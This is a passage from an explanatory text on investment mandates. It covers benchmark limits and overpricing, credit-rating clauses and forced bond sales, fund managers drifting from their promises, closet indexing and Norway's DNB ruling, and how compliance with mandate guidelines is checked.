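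| | Benchmark weight | Manager's weight | Active weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 10.0% | 5.0% | −5.0 points |
| After the rise | 18.2% | 9.5% | −8.7 points |

If the limit allowed an active weight of only 5 points, the manager would now have to buy more of the company. A tracking-error limit has a similar effect because the underweight position and its risk have both grown. When many managers have the same limit, their purchases push the price up further, which makes overpriced shares more volatile.

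The limit has the opposite effect on an underpriced share. The manager is overweight, so a price rise makes the position too large and forces the manager to sell, which dampens the rise. Buffa and colleagues show that the two effects do not cancel out across the market. Betting against overpriced shares puts more money at risk than holding the same number of underpriced ones, and the overpriced shares are also more volatile. The limit therefore restricts managers more when they bet against overpriced shares, which leaves the market as a whole overpriced.

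Their theory of the contract leads to limits on total risk rather than tracking error. They separately assume limits relative to a benchmark and find the same effects on prices.

Japan's stock market bubble shows how strong the pressure could be. Buffa and colleagues cite a 2015 International Monetary Fund working paper in which Japan's share of the MSCI World index rose from 21% in 1983 to 51% in 1989. A manager allowed to hold 10 percentage points less than the index had to keep at least 11% in Japan at the start and 41% at the end. If Japan's share rose entirely because of prices, the original 11% would have grown to about 33% without any trades, and the manager would have had to buy more Japanese shares during the bubble to reach 41%.

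There is also broader evidence that volatile US shares have earned lower returns than less volatile ones, as the model predicts, but other theories predict this too. Investors who cannot borrow may buy risky shares for higher returns, which raises their price. Buffa and colleagues reply that borrowing limits can explain why risky shares earn too little for their risk, but not why they sometimes earn less than safe ones. Disagreement among investors is another possible cause.

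In the published article, Buffa, Vayanos and Woolley (2022) added empirical support for the main mechanisms and used market data to infer how tightly managers' limits bind. This is stronger evidence than theory alone, but the estimate is reliable only if the model behind it is. Researchers who had the actual mandates could check whether managers bought because they had reached their limits.

### Credit ratings and forced selling

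Bond mandates can make many managers sell at once because the mandates often refer to the same few credit ratings. Ratings are convenient for contracts because they are public and easy for a custodian to check, but they can also turn a small change in a rating agency's opinion into a large order to sell. For example, a one-step downgrade from BBB− takes a bond out of investment grade, the category that many cautious investors require.

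*The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets* (Baghai, Becker and Pitschner, 2022) analyses the text of bond funds' mandates. By 2020, 94% of US funds and 65% of European ones used ratings. The share that did not use them had fallen by almost half since 2010, even though the financial crisis had exposed serious weaknesses in ratings. Baghai and colleagues think this points to a lack of practical alternatives.

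Figures on how common rating clauses are don't measure what the clauses cost. A fund may use ratings to describe its strategy or to limit the portfolio's average rating, without having to sell each bond that is downgraded. The cost also depends on how quickly the manager must act and how many other investors are selling.

Suppose a bond trades at £90 before a downgrade, falls to £80 while constrained investors sell, and then recovers to £87. An owner whose manager sells at £80 loses £10 a bond, while one whose manager waits loses £3. The £7 difference is the cost of selling at the bottom. The buyer gains that £7, so for the market as a whole it is mostly a transfer. The price fall does wider harm if it makes borrowing more expensive for sound companies or forces other investors to sell.

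The best-known evidence on such sales comes from insurers' transactions from 2001 to 2005, which Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad studied in *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market* (2009). Insurers held more than a third of all investment-grade corporate bonds, and regulation either barred them from holding lower-rated bonds or required them to hold much more capital against those bonds. The insurers under the most regulatory pressure were more likely to sell after a downgrade. Bonds that insurers were likely to be forced to sell fell in price and later recovered, and the effect appeared larger when the insurance industry was in trouble.

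The recovery after the fall suggests that the sellers had to accept a temporarily low price. A downgrade is bad news in itself, but if the bonds had fallen only because their issuers had become riskier, there would be no reason to expect a systematic recovery.

### Is the mandate to blame?

Ellul and colleagues measured the effect of insurance regulation, not of contracts between owners and managers. A pension fund's rating clause might cause the same kind of sale, or it might give the manager months to find a buyer. An insurer could also write its regulatory limits into an outside manager's mandate. The contract would then require the sale, but the insurer would still have a regulatory reason to want the bond sold if the clause were deleted.

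Client withdrawals may also force a manager to sell whatever the mandate permits. If the withdrawals follow bad news about a company, its bonds may fall because of the news rather than the sales. Choi, Hoseinzade and Shin (2020), in *Corporate bond mutual funds and asset fire sales*, separated the two effects by comparing bonds from the same issuer held by funds with different withdrawals. They found little evidence that withdrawals caused fire-sale prices, and attributed this to how the funds managed their liquidity. This makes withdrawals a less convincing general explanation for forced selling, and shows that large holders can sometimes sell without much damage.

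Flows may still affect a market by removing its usual buyers. Giannetti and Jotikasthira (2025) studied bond funds that normally buy when others need to sell. They found that investment-grade bonds had become more exposed to withdrawals from these funds, and that the missing purchases helped explain which bonds suffered most at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The outcome resembles He and Xiong's capital immobility, except that these buyers lacked money rather than the authority to buy.

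Bank regulation can cause price falls too. Rapp and Waibel (2025) found that US bank dealers reduced their bond holdings near the end of each quarter, when some regulatory requirements constrain them more. The dealers sold investment-grade bonds to institutional investors and lower-rated bonds to dealers outside the banking system, and accepted lower prices for both. These sales are a cost of bank regulation, and a researcher who ignored them could wrongly attribute the price falls to asset owners' mandates.

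Investors that react slowly may not be able to steady the market. In *Simulating Stress in the UK Corporate Bond Market*, how much price falls grew depended on how close investors were to their regulatory limits. Pension funds reacted slowly, so they only partly offset the falls. A narrow mandate could be one reason for the delay, but so could trustees' meetings or a general preference for stable portfolios.

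A direct test of what rating clauses cost would compare funds that hold the same downgraded bond under different mandates, one requiring a prompt sale and the other leaving the timing to the manager. The funds would need similar withdrawals and no difference in regulatory capital. Baghai and colleagues' work on the text of mandates could help researchers find such pairs. Neither of the 2025 studies makes this comparison, so neither estimates that cost.

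An asset owner can still limit its exposure to forced selling. The mandate can ban purchases below a given rating but treat a later downgrade as a passive breach, which gives the manager several months to sell. The manager might then hold a bond whose credit quality keeps falling, so the owner would need a cap on total holdings of downgraded bonds and a prompt report on each one. These terms would keep most of the rating limit's protection without requiring the manager to sell at the same time as other investors.

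## Do managers stay within what they promised?

Outsiders don't know how often managers breach the guidelines of separate accounts, because the guidelines, the holdings and any exceptions the client granted are private. Researchers have mostly studied mutual funds, because these must publish their strategies, benchmarks and holdings. Beber, Brandt and colleagues put the assets of actively managed US mutual funds at $13.9 trillion in 2019, most of it households' retirement savings. A household can't question its manager every quarter as a pension fund can, so mutual funds may well stray further than institutional accounts.

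Most of this research also concerns promises that are looser than a hard limit, such as following a certain strategy, holding bonds of a certain quality or managing actively. A manager can disappoint investors on all of these without breaching any limit.

### Which funds restrict their managers?

US funds had to declare in regulatory filings whether they allowed practices such as short selling. Almazan, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Why constrain your mutual fund manager?*, studied the restrictions on US share funds from 1994 to 2000. Restrictions were more common where insiders (people connected with the management company) held more of the fund's board seats. This fits the idea that limits substitute for monitoring, because insiders are less likely than independent directors to challenge the manager.

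Funds with many restrictions earned about the same risk-adjusted returns as funds with few. Fund companies may mostly restrict managers who would make little use of the freedom, for example by banning short selling for a manager who never sells short. That would explain the similar returns even if limits can waste a manager's skill, as the transfer coefficient implies. The result therefore does not show that an asset owner could add limits to any mandate without lowering risk-adjusted returns.

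### Benchmarks that do not match the fund

Suppose a fund's stated benchmark is an index of large companies, but the fund actually holds small ones. In one year the fund returns 9%, the large-company index returns 8%, and a small-company index returns 10%. The prospectus shows the fund 1 percentage point ahead of its benchmark, although it trails the index that matches its holdings by 1 point.

Such mismatches are common. *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry* (Sensoy, 2009) found that almost one-third of actively managed, diversified US share funds stated a benchmark that did not match their style. The mismatch could be in company size or in the choice between value shares, which look cheap relative to profits or assets, and growth shares. Alpha Architect (2024) summarised a later study that tracked declared benchmarks over time and found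 a mismatch rate of 45% at the start of the period.

If benchmark mismatches were innocent mistakes, they should make funds look better about as often as they make them look worse. Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley (2018), in *Benchmark Discrepancies and Mutual Fund Performance Evaluation*, used each fund's holdings to find the index that fitted it best. Funds with the wrong benchmark tended to be riskier than that benchmark suggested. On average, they beat it before adjustment for risk but generally trailed the index that fitted their holdings.

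Sensoy found that better performance against the stated benchmark helped a fund attract new money, even after he allowed for measures that captured its style better. Some funds also replace their benchmark and present past results against the new one. Advisor Perspectives' *Lies, Damn Lies and Performance Benchmarks* (2022) describes a study by Kevin Mullally and Andrea Rossi of active funds from 2006 to 2018, which found that funds used such changes to improve their apparent record. Funds that changed benchmarks received unusually large inflows over the next five years.

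A mutual fund's benchmark is usually just a comparison, so a fund that ignores it breaks no rule. In a separate account, the same manager would soon have trouble staying within a tracking-error limit. Small and large companies often perform very differently, so a portfolio of small companies measured against a large-company benchmark would use up much of the limit. The client would also have to agree to any change of benchmark.

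### Straying from the stated strategy

A prospectus also describes the strategy in words, which are harder to compare with a portfolio. Abis and Lines (2024), in *Broken promises, competition, and capital allocation in the mutual fund industry*, grouped funds whose prospectuses described similar strategies, then measured how far each fund's holdings were from its group's average. Investors withdrew money from funds that moved away from their group and added it to funds that outperformed their group. Abis and Lines used an instrumental variable, a technique for separating cause from coincidence, to check that the distance itself caused the withdrawals.

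Managers therefore face a trade-off, because they cannot outperform similar funds without holding different investments. But how far a fund's holdings differ from those of similar funds is an imperfect measure of whether its manager has broken a promise. If all the funds that promise to buy neglected companies drift into popular ones together, none of them appears to stray. A fund that finds neglected companies its rivals have missed does appear to stray, even though it has done what its prospectus describes.

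Earlier studies disagreed on whether funds that drift from their stated objective perform better. Chen, Cohen and Gurun (2021), in *Don't Take Their Word for It*, list three in which share funds that drifted did better than others, and two in which consistent funds did. An asset owner has reason to object to drift even when it improves performance. If a manager hired to invest in small European companies moves into large ones, the owner may end up with the same shares in two accounts and pay both managers for them.

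### Taking more risk after poor results

Managers can also change how much risk they take without changing what they claim to do. In *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), Brown, Harlow and Starks examined 334 growth-oriented US funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year tended to increase their volatility in the rest of the year more than funds that were ahead. The authors compared the fund industry to a tournament, in which a competitor who is behind has little to lose by gambling.

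Suppose a manager with a tracking error of 2% is 2 points behind the benchmark in June. If the manager has no skill and returns are normally distributed, the chance of catching up by December is about 8%. If the manager doubles the tracking error to 4%, that chance rises to 24%. However, the chance of finishing more than 5 points behind rises from 2% to 14%, and the clients bear that loss. A mandate with a 4% limit would allow the manager to do this.

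The way managers are paid makes such gambles tempting. *Peer versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers* found that the pay of 71% of managers depended on their results relative to similar funds rather than to an index alone. But it also links this kind of pay to more effort and better performance before fees, so encouraging gambles is not its only effect.

The pattern itself is also disputed. Jeffrey Busse, in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2001), repeated the test with daily returns, which measure volatility more accurately than monthly ones, and found no such behaviour. Huang, Sialm and Zhang, in *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance* (2011), avoided part of this measurement problem by comparing the volatility of the shares a fund currently held with the volatility of its past returns. Funds that increased their risk later performed worse than funds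 that kept it stable.

The funds' poor results afterwards suggest that many of the changes in risk served the manager, or that weaker managers change risk more often. If skilled managers had been raising risk because they had found good opportunities, their funds should have done better. Under either explanation, the asset owner has reason to ask about a sudden rise in forecast tracking error, even when the figure is well within the limit.

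### Bond funds that look safer than their holdings

The most contested evidence concerns bond funds and Morningstar, whose ratings many investors and advisers use to choose funds. Morningstar places each bond fund in a "style box" according to its credit quality and its sensitivity to interest rates. To assess credit quality, it asks each fund what percentage of its portfolio is in AAA bonds, AA bonds and so on. Chen and colleagues compared these reports with the funds' actual holdings, using credit ratings they collected themselves. Their sample covered 675 US funds between 2003 and 2018, excluding government and municipal bond funds and those with incomplete data.

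The researchers call a fund misclassified if its actual holdings would put it in a different box. As many as 31.4% of the funds rated as high or medium quality were misclassified in 2018. The share depends on how the researchers match ratings to bonds, and their baseline method gives about 24% for the period after 2016. Nearly all the discrepancies made funds look safer than their holdings were.

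Misclassified funds returned about 0.37 percentage points a year more than the funds Morningstar compared them with. They had 0.38 more stars on Morningstar's five-star scale, charged annual fees 0.11 points higher and were 12% more likely to attract net new money. When Chen and colleagues compared them with funds that held similarly risky bonds, the extra return disappeared.

Morningstar called the suggestion that funds misreport a "leap in logic" and attributed the gap between the funds' reports and its own ratings to unrated bonds (Merrefield, 2019, *Are 30% of bond funds riskier than they appear?*). A city might have a good credit rating while the bond that pays for its new city hall has none. The fund manager would reasonably count that bond as safe, but Morningstar's formula treated unrated bonds as low quality.

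Averages from the researchers' own data support part of this explanation:

| Share of the average portfolio | According to the funds | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade (BBB or higher) | 72.2% | 68.2% |
| Below investment grade | 26.1% | 25.2% |
| Unrated | 1.7% | 6.5% |

On average, the funds reported slightly more poorly rated bonds than the researchers found, so they were not hiding them. Almost the whole gap between the funds' reports and the researchers' figures comes from bonds that the researchers counted as unrated and the funds mostly counted as investment grade. This also explains why the errors run in one direction, since a formula that assumes the worst about unrated bonds is unlikely to make a fund look too safe.

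Misclassifications also rose sharply around the time Morningstar changed its formula, in August 2010, to penalise weak bonds much more heavily. Counting each fund once a quarter, Chen and colleagues found no more than nine cases a year through 2009, then 147 in 2010 and 307 in 2011. Under the old formula, moving a tenth of a portfolio from AAA to B bonds raised its risk score by half a rating step, while under the new one it added about nine times the score of a portfolio held entirely in AA bonds. Funds may have responded by making their reports look better, but the new formula would also have magnified differences that already existed.

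Chen and colleagues replied that their results hold when they drop every fund with any unrated bonds. That test must rest on a small part of their data, because more than 90% of their quarterly observations include at least some unrated bonds. Their other replies are stronger. Among corporate bonds with maturities of 3.5 to 6 years, unrated ones yielded 6.4% on average when issued, much closer to the 8.1% on junk bonds than to the 2.8% on bonds rated A or BBB. Misclassified funds also did worse than similar funds in months when junk bonds fell sharply and better when junk bonds rose sharply, which would not happen if the funds were full of safe but unrated municipal bonds.

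Morningstar also objected that its stars depend on a fund's broader category rather than its style box, as PLANADVISER's *Is Bond Fund Misclassification a Serious Problem?* reports. Chen and colleagues answered that misclassified funds have more stars than other funds in the same category. The two sides still disagreed when the paper appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in August 2021. Financial advisers complained that the paper named no examples.

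There is good evidence that many funds were riskier than their classification indicated, but weaker evidence that managers intended to deceive. Funds were somewhat more likely to become misclassified after poor returns, which suggests a possible motive, but the statistical link is weak.

Morningstar had already announced, in *Morningstar's Fixed-Income Style Box Frequently Asked Questions (2019)*, that it would switch from surveys to figures calculated from holdings, because it had never been able to ensure that all funds followed the same standards. But the method in Morningstar (2022) still used managers' reports for most funds. The method now leaves unrated bonds out of the average, gives no style box to a fund with more than 10% in them, and has returned to a scale with equal steps between ratings. On that scale, a fund with 90% in AAA bonds and 10% in B bonds, which are well below investment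 grade, would average about AA and count as high quality.

An asset owner with a separate account does not need to rely on such surveys, because the custodian knows which bonds the account holds. But the owner and the manager can still disagree about an unrated bond, so the guidelines should specify whether the manager may use its own rating.

### Active share and closet indexing

The fee models predicted that managers may be too cautious as well as too bold. The extreme case of caution is closet indexing, in which the manager holds almost the same portfolio that investors could get from a cheap index fund.

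Martijn Cremers and Antti Petajisto proposed a simple measure of this in *How Active Is Your Fund Manager?* (2009). Active share is half the sum of the absolute active weights:

active share = ½ × Σ |portfolio weight − benchmark weight|

In the earlier example, a manager was 3 points overweight in an oil company and 4 points underweight in a bank. If the manager made up the remaining 1 point with small overweights in other companies, active share would be ½ × (3 + 4 + 1), or 4%. The formula halves the sum because total overweights equal total underweights. For a fund that neither borrows nor sells short, active share runs from zero for a perfect copy of the index to 100% for a fund that holds none of the index's companies.

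Unlike tracking error, active share needs no risk model and does not change when markets become more volatile. But it ignores how the positions interact. Replacing one oil company with another raises active share as much as replacing it with a software company, although the second change is usually a much bigger bet. Researchers therefore often use both measures.

Cremers and Petajisto found that funds with high active share tended to beat their benchmarks, and funds with low active share tended to trail them after costs. Fund companies liked this finding because it suggested investors could pick good managers in advance. Andrea Frazzini, Jacques Friedman and Lukasz Pomorski, who worked for the asset manager AQR, disputed it in *Deactivating Active Share*. According to LeCompte's *Fund Activeness Predicts Performance?*, they compared the most and least active funds within each of 17 benchmarks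 from 1980 to 2009 and found no consistent advantage for either.

Comparing funds that share a benchmark is fairer, because funds that invest in small companies usually have high active share and may do well or badly for reasons unrelated to skill. Cremers and colleagues found that high active share went with better results mainly when a fund's stated benchmark matched its holdings. On this evidence, active share is a poor guide to which managers will beat their benchmarks, but it can still help identify those who are making little effort to do so.

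### How common is closet indexing?

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, searched for closet indexers in 2016. It started with more than 2,600 share funds that were at least a decade old, had over €50 million and charged at least 0.65% a year without describing themselves as index funds. It had enough data on 1,251 of them for 2012 to 2014. In *ESMA's Supervisory work on potential closet index tracking*, the answer depends heavily on the threshold:

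| Criteria | Share of funds | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Active share below 60%, tracking error below 4% | 15% | 188 |
| Active share below 50%, tracking error below 3% | 7% | 88 |
| Same as above, and R² above 0.95 | 5% | 63 |

R² is the proportion of the variation in a fund's returns explained by movements in the benchmark. ESMA also read the documents of the funds it had identified, removed those that disclosed their limited freedom, and found that the vast majority described themselves as active.

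ESMA called the results a first step, and they can be misleading in concentrated markets. A manager who chooses companies worth 80% of an index, and holds them in proportion to their size, has an active share of only 20%. Those companies might number in the hundreds in a broad market but only a dozen in a small one, where a manager can leave out most of the companies and still look like a closet indexer. Low tracking error may also just reflect a calm market.

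National regulators could look at each fund more closely. Luxembourg's regulator, the CSSF (2017), carried out its own investigation and found no closet indexers apart from one case still under scrutiny, according to *KPMG Luxembourg's CSSF's work on closet index tracking*. Luxembourg has an interest in protecting the reputation of its large fund industry, but a regulator that can question managers has better information than a statistical screen provides. Together, the two results suggest that ESMA's 15% is probably too high, though one country's result cannot establish the true figure.

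Investors in these funds seem to do worse. Danieli, Harris and Pichini (2020), in *Closet indexing indicators and investor outcomes*, studied EU share funds with active mandates from 2010 to 2018 and found that funds with signs of closet indexing tended to perform worse, even after adjustment for risk. A fund that copies an index perfectly trails it by the fund's costs every year, while a more active fund with the same costs has a chance of earning them back.

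### The DNB ruling

In a rare case, a Norwegian court decided how active an active fund must be. DNB, the country's largest financial institution, charged 1.8% a year for a group of funds that invested in Norwegian shares and 0.3% for its index funds. In 2015 the financial regulator ordered DNB to manage the funds more actively or charge less. The Norwegian Consumer Council then sued for a partial refund for 2010 to 2014 on behalf of about 180,000 investors.

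In the fund rules, DNB promised the "highest possible relative performance" against the index, but also a portfolio that "largely reflects the total market", and it set no minimum active share or tracking error. DNB argued that it only had to give investors a genuine chance of beating the index after costs. The district court agreed, but the appeal court did not, and in February 2020 the Supreme Court of Norway (2020) unanimously sided with the investors.

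The judges read the documents as an ordinary saver would. Such a person would expect neither a portfolio very different from the market nor a near copy of it. DNB therefore owed it to investors to take a moderate level of relative risk over the years. If it wanted to protect them from underperformance by staying close to the index, it should have clearly told them.

The funds' average active share was 12.25% and their tracking error 1.28%, both the lowest among the Norwegian funds in the comparisons before the court. DNB's internal guidelines had set a normal range of 2% to 4% for tracking error. This was probably awkward for DNB, because it suggested that the manager had once understood the mandate differently.

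The court also considered what expert witnesses called active cost, which is how much the active part of the portfolio must outperform to cover the fee on the whole portfolio. Because 12.25% of DNB's portfolio differed from the index, the shares it chose had to beat the ones they replaced by 14.7 percentage points a year to cover the 1.8% fee. If 60% had differed, 3 points would have been enough.

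Tracking error leads to the same conclusion. To match DNB's own index fund after fees, the active funds had to beat the index by about 1.5 percentage points a year. A manager with no skill would do this in about one year in eight with a tracking error of 1.28%, and in nearly one year in three with a tracking error of 3%, the middle of DNB's internal range.

DNB pointed out that the funds had beaten the index by an average of 2.13 points a year after costs between 2005 and 2009. The court gave this little weight because much of it came from 2009 and the aftermath of the financial crisis. But if the court's figure of 5.67 points for 2009 was calculated on the same basis, the funds still beat the index by an average of about 1.2 points a year in the other four years. A stronger objection to DNB's argument is that good results in one period do not show how actively it managed the funds in the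 next. The judges also rejected the amount of research as a defence, because the analysts' ideas had barely affected the portfolio.

DNB had to refund 0.8% of each investor's holding per year, which reduced the fee from 1.8% to 1.0%. The refunds came to about NOK 286 million, and lost returns on that money brought the total to roughly NOK 350 million, or €35 million by the estimate in Oxford Law Blogs (2020). The judges had no market price for a barely active fund, so they set the reduction at their discretion. They observed that an informed investor could have split the money between an index fund and a more active one. For example, putting 80% in DNB's index fund and 20% in a fund with an active share of 61% and a fee of 1.8% would have given the same active share as DNB's funds for 0.6% a year, well below the 1.0% that investors still paid after the refund.

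The ruling shows that a vague objective can bind a manager, but the investors needed a regulator's order, a class action and nearly four years in court to enforce it. The two lower courts had also interpreted the same documents in opposite ways. A pension fund can avoid most of this trouble by writing a minimum tracking error into the guidelines.

### What is known about institutional accounts

Pension funds and other institutions have better information and advice than the savers in DNB's funds. *Asset managers* (Gerakos, Linnainmaa and Morse, 2019) provides some evidence on how their managers perform, using data on $18 trillion of institutional money from 2000 to 2012. Actively managed accounts beat their strategies' benchmarks by 0.88 percentage points a year before fees and 0.44 after fees.

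Gerakos and colleagues then estimated which mix of standard indexes best reproduced the accounts' returns. The outperformance came from factor exposures, which are tilts towards broad groups of securities such as smaller companies, and not from skill in choosing individual securities. This resembles the earlier case of mutual funds that beat a badly matched benchmark. A client that pays a manager to choose companies may not want to pay for a tilt it could have bought more cheaply.

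However, the clients may have known about the tilts and wanted them. Gerakos and colleagues found that institutions would not have earned more return per unit of risk by building efficient portfolios from the index funds and institutional mutual funds available at the time. The tilts may also have been within the accounts' limits, which researchers cannot determine from returns alone.

To measure how often managers breach institutional mandates, researchers would need each account's guidelines, daily holdings and any waivers from the client. They would also have to separate active breaches from passive ones, since a manager with many passive breaches may simply have invested in a volatile market. Custodians and managers' compliance systems already hold some of these records, but a breach appears there only if someone has turned the guideline into a test that can detect it.

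## Who checks compliance, and what can a check see?

Anyone who codes a guideline as a computer test has to settle questions that its wording leaves open. Suppose a guideline caps any one issuer at 5%, and the portfolio is worth £100 million, including £8 million of cash. The manager holds £3 million of a carmaker's shares and £1.6 million of bonds from the carmaker's finance subsidiary, and has paid £0.1 million for options on the shares. The options currently gain or lose about as much as £0.8 million of the shares would.

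| How the compliance team codes the cap | Holding | Portfolio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only, options at their price | £3.1m | £100m | 3.1% |
| Parent and subsidiary, options at their price | £4.7m | £100m | 4.7% |
| Parent and subsidiary, options at their exposure | £5.4m | £100m | 5.4% |
| Parent and subsidiary, options at their price, cash left out | £4.7m | £92m | 5.1% |

The portfolio passes on the first two readings and fails on the last two, yet all four fit the words "no more than 5% in any one issuer".

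A carmaker's subsidiary would probably be in trouble if the carmaker were, which is a good reason to count the two as one issuer. European law does this for UCITS funds when companies consolidate their accounts, although national regulators may allow up to 20% of a fund in one group. The compliance team then needs a database that links every security to its issuer and every issuer to its parent, and has to update it after each takeover. If a portfolio has 3% in each of two companies that merge, it then has 6% in one issuer, even though the manager hasn't traded.

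The cap should count options at their exposure, for the same reason as futures contracts. Norway's oil fund treats derivatives this way when it measures its split between shares and bonds, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures* for 2025. The denominator can also change for reasons unrelated to the carmaker. If the client withdraws £10 million of other assets, a 4.7% holding becomes 5.2%.

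The result of a check also depends on how recent its prices are. Suppose a holding was worth £4.9 million at last night's close and the shares have risen by 3% this morning. An order for another £50,000 takes it to 4.95% of the portfolio at last night's prices but to 5.09% at current ones. The system also has to include orders that are still open. If two traders each order £80,000 of the shares at last night's price, either order alone would leave the holding at 4.98%, but together they take it to 5.06%.

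An asset owner can settle most of this by defining terms in the guidelines. Before the account opens, it can also ask the manager to run a few awkward examples through its system and show the results. This takes an afternoon and would uncover a misunderstanding before it costs money.

### Before and after the trade

A pre-trade check tests the portfolio as it would look after the order is filled. The system checks that portfolio against each limit, then lets the order pass, shows a warning or blocks it. A block suits a clear prohibition, such as a ban on tobacco shares. A warning is better where the data may be wrong or the guideline needs interpretation, for example when a bond has no credit rating.

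Traders can usually dismiss minor warnings, but someone outside the trading desk should decide whether to lift a block on a trade and should record the reason. A compliance officer can override a false alarm, but only the client can waive a limit that applies.

Blocks can backfire if their rules are too simple. Suppose a holding has a 5% limit, a price rise has taken it to 6%, and the manager wants to sell enough to bring it down to 5.5%. A test that rejects every order that leaves the holding above 5% would stop the manager from reducing the breach. The code has to distinguish trades that increase an excess from trades that reduce it.

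False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a firm places 2,000 orders a day and two of them would break a limit. A check that catches both, but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, produces about 22 alerts, of which 20 are false. Staff who see this every day may start dismissing alerts without reading them, including the two real ones.

An end-of-day check repeats the tests with closing prices, new credit ratings and the trades that brokers completed. It finds passive breaches, which a pre-trade check cannot prevent because there is no order to stop. Norway's fund may hold at most 10% of the votes in any listed company except property companies, and its largest such holding was 9.7% at the end of 2025. If that company bought back and cancelled just over 3% of its shares, the fund would exceed the limit without trading. However, a test run only at the close will miss a position that the manager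 buys in the morning and sells in the afternoon.

### Correcting a breach and paying for it

After a breach, the compliance team has to decide whether it was active or passive, because this usually determines who bears any loss. For an active breach, the manager normally restores the portfolio and compensates the client for any loss, while the client keeps any gain. For a passive breach, the manager gets time, called a cure period, to bring the portfolio back within the limit and owes nothing for the price movement. A passive breach can become active if the manager buys more or lets the cure period run out.

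The manager has a financial reason to call a doubtful case passive, and its own staff usually classify the breach first. An owner can reduce this problem by asking for the trades and prices behind each breach as well as the label.

The size of the loss can also be disputed. Suppose a manager buys £0.5 million too much of a company, and the shares fall by 10% before anyone notices. The client has lost £50,000 on the excess. But if the benchmark fell by 8% over the same days, the money would probably have lost £40,000 elsewhere, and the manager could argue that it owes only £10,000. LACERA's damages clause refers to California law rather than to a formula, and limits damages to what the parties could reasonably have foreseen when they signed. Agreeing on a method of calculation in advance would avoid this dispute.

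### Who checks the manager?

The manager's own compliance staff make the first check. A 2003 SEC rule requires every registered US investment adviser to have written compliance policies, review them at least once a year and appoint a chief compliance officer. Under a companion rule for mutual funds, the fund's board approves this officer's appointment and pay, receives a written report each year and must agree to any dismissal. A client with a separate account has none of these powers, and the person who checks compliance with its guidelines works for the firm being checked.

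Brokers add a second set of pre-trade limits. Under the market-access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, a broker that gives customers access to an exchange must have automatic controls that reject orders exceeding preset credit or capital thresholds, or orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer cannot switch them off. They protect the broker and the market. A £500,000 order that takes a pension fund over its 5% cap would look ordinary to the broker, because the broker does not know the mandate.

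A custodian or depositary is better placed to check compliance with the mandate because it has its own record of the holdings. Each UCITS fund must have a depositary, which must be a separate company from the manager. The depositary has to monitor the fund's cash, verify that the fund keeps to its investment limits, and refuse instructions that conflict with the law or the fund's rules. If it loses securities in its custody, it normally has to replace them. A custodian for a separate account usually has no general duty to check compliance with the guidelines, so an owner that wants these checks has to arrange and pay for them.

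An owner that relies on the manager's reports may learn of a breach late. LACERA's manager has until the tenth of each month to report on the month before, so a breach on 1 January could go unreported until 10 February. LACERA can look at the custodian's records sooner. Under the contract, passive negligence by LACERA does not relieve the manager of its duty to indemnify, which makes it hard for the manager to argue that LACERA should have noticed the breach.

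Auditors come last and often test something narrower than clients assume. LACERA wants an annual auditor's opinion on how the manager calculates and presents its performance, not on whether it kept to the guidelines. Many managers separately commission an audit of their internal controls, but the auditor tests a sample, which can easily miss a rare problem. If 4% of a year's overrides were improper, a random sample of 25 overrides would include no improper ones 36% of the time.

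Several layers of checking help most when they fail for different reasons. If the manager and the custodian each miss one breach in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if they buy the same database of issuers and it links a carmaker's subsidiary to the wrong parent, both will miss the same breach.

### Norway's published record

Norway's oil fund is one of the few large investors that publish a record of their breaches. The figures below come from the 2025 edition and from Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures* for 2023.

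| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Material breaches of the ministry's mandate | 1 | 0 |
| Unwanted incidents of all kinds | 173 | 178 |
| Incidents that NBIM considered significant or critical | 6 | 9 |
| Estimated financial impact | NOK 1.2 billion | NOK 142 million |

The number of incidents hardly changed, while their cost fell by almost 90%. Most incidents in both years cost nothing, so a count alone is weak evidence of how well an organisation controls its risks.

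The 2023 breach happened because NBIM used the wrong data to calculate how the government bonds in the ministry's benchmark index should be split between currencies. Ingram's *He entered the wrong date and lost $92 million* quotes the Financial Times, which put the loss at NOK 980 million and reported that the error left the fund with slightly too much in US bonds. The loss was about 0.006% of the fund's value, far too little to stand out in its returns. An automatic check would also have missed the error if it compared the portfolio with the same faulty benchmark.

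The bank's executive board has set a tolerance for operational losses and gains. The probability that they total NOK 1 billion or more within twelve months must be below 20%. The 2023 total exceeded that amount, yet the board reported that the estimated risk had stayed within the tolerance all year. This is possible because an event with a probability just under 20% happens in almost one year out of five. One bad year therefore cannot easily prove the estimate wrong, so an outsider has to examine how NBIM produces it.

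One of the significant incidents in 2025 was a breach of mandate by an external manager that NBIM had hired, but NBIM recorded no material breach of the ministry's mandate that year. A large fund has several levels of mandate, and a breach at a lower level doesn't necessarily breach the mandate above it. There may also have been minor breaches of the ministry's mandate, since the annual total includes only material ones.

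### What a compliant portfolio can hide

Norges Bank's Supervisory Council, which reports to parliament, also supervises the Norwegian fund. Its *Report for 2023* (2024) confirms that NBIM had told the ministry and the council about the benchmark error. According to the report, the council has a legal right to all information about the bank and can hire outside experts. But its supervision does not extend to how the executive board exercises its discretion. The council may review the processes and documents behind a decision, but not whether the decision was a good one.

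Compliance checks have much the same limit, even where no law imposes it. Software can't distinguish shares bought after careful research from shares bought to support the price for another client or to put a fashionable name in the quarterly report. Research records and emails may reveal the purpose, but someone has to read them. Effort is just as hard to measure, because an idle manager who copies the benchmark will pass almost every test except a minimum tracking error.

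A compliance check also doesn't test whether the mandate suits the client. If a pension fund will need half its money in two years and its guidelines call for a portfolio of small companies, the manager can comply fully while the fund runs into serious trouble. Judging suitability is the job of the trustees and their advisers, not of anyone involved in the daily checks.

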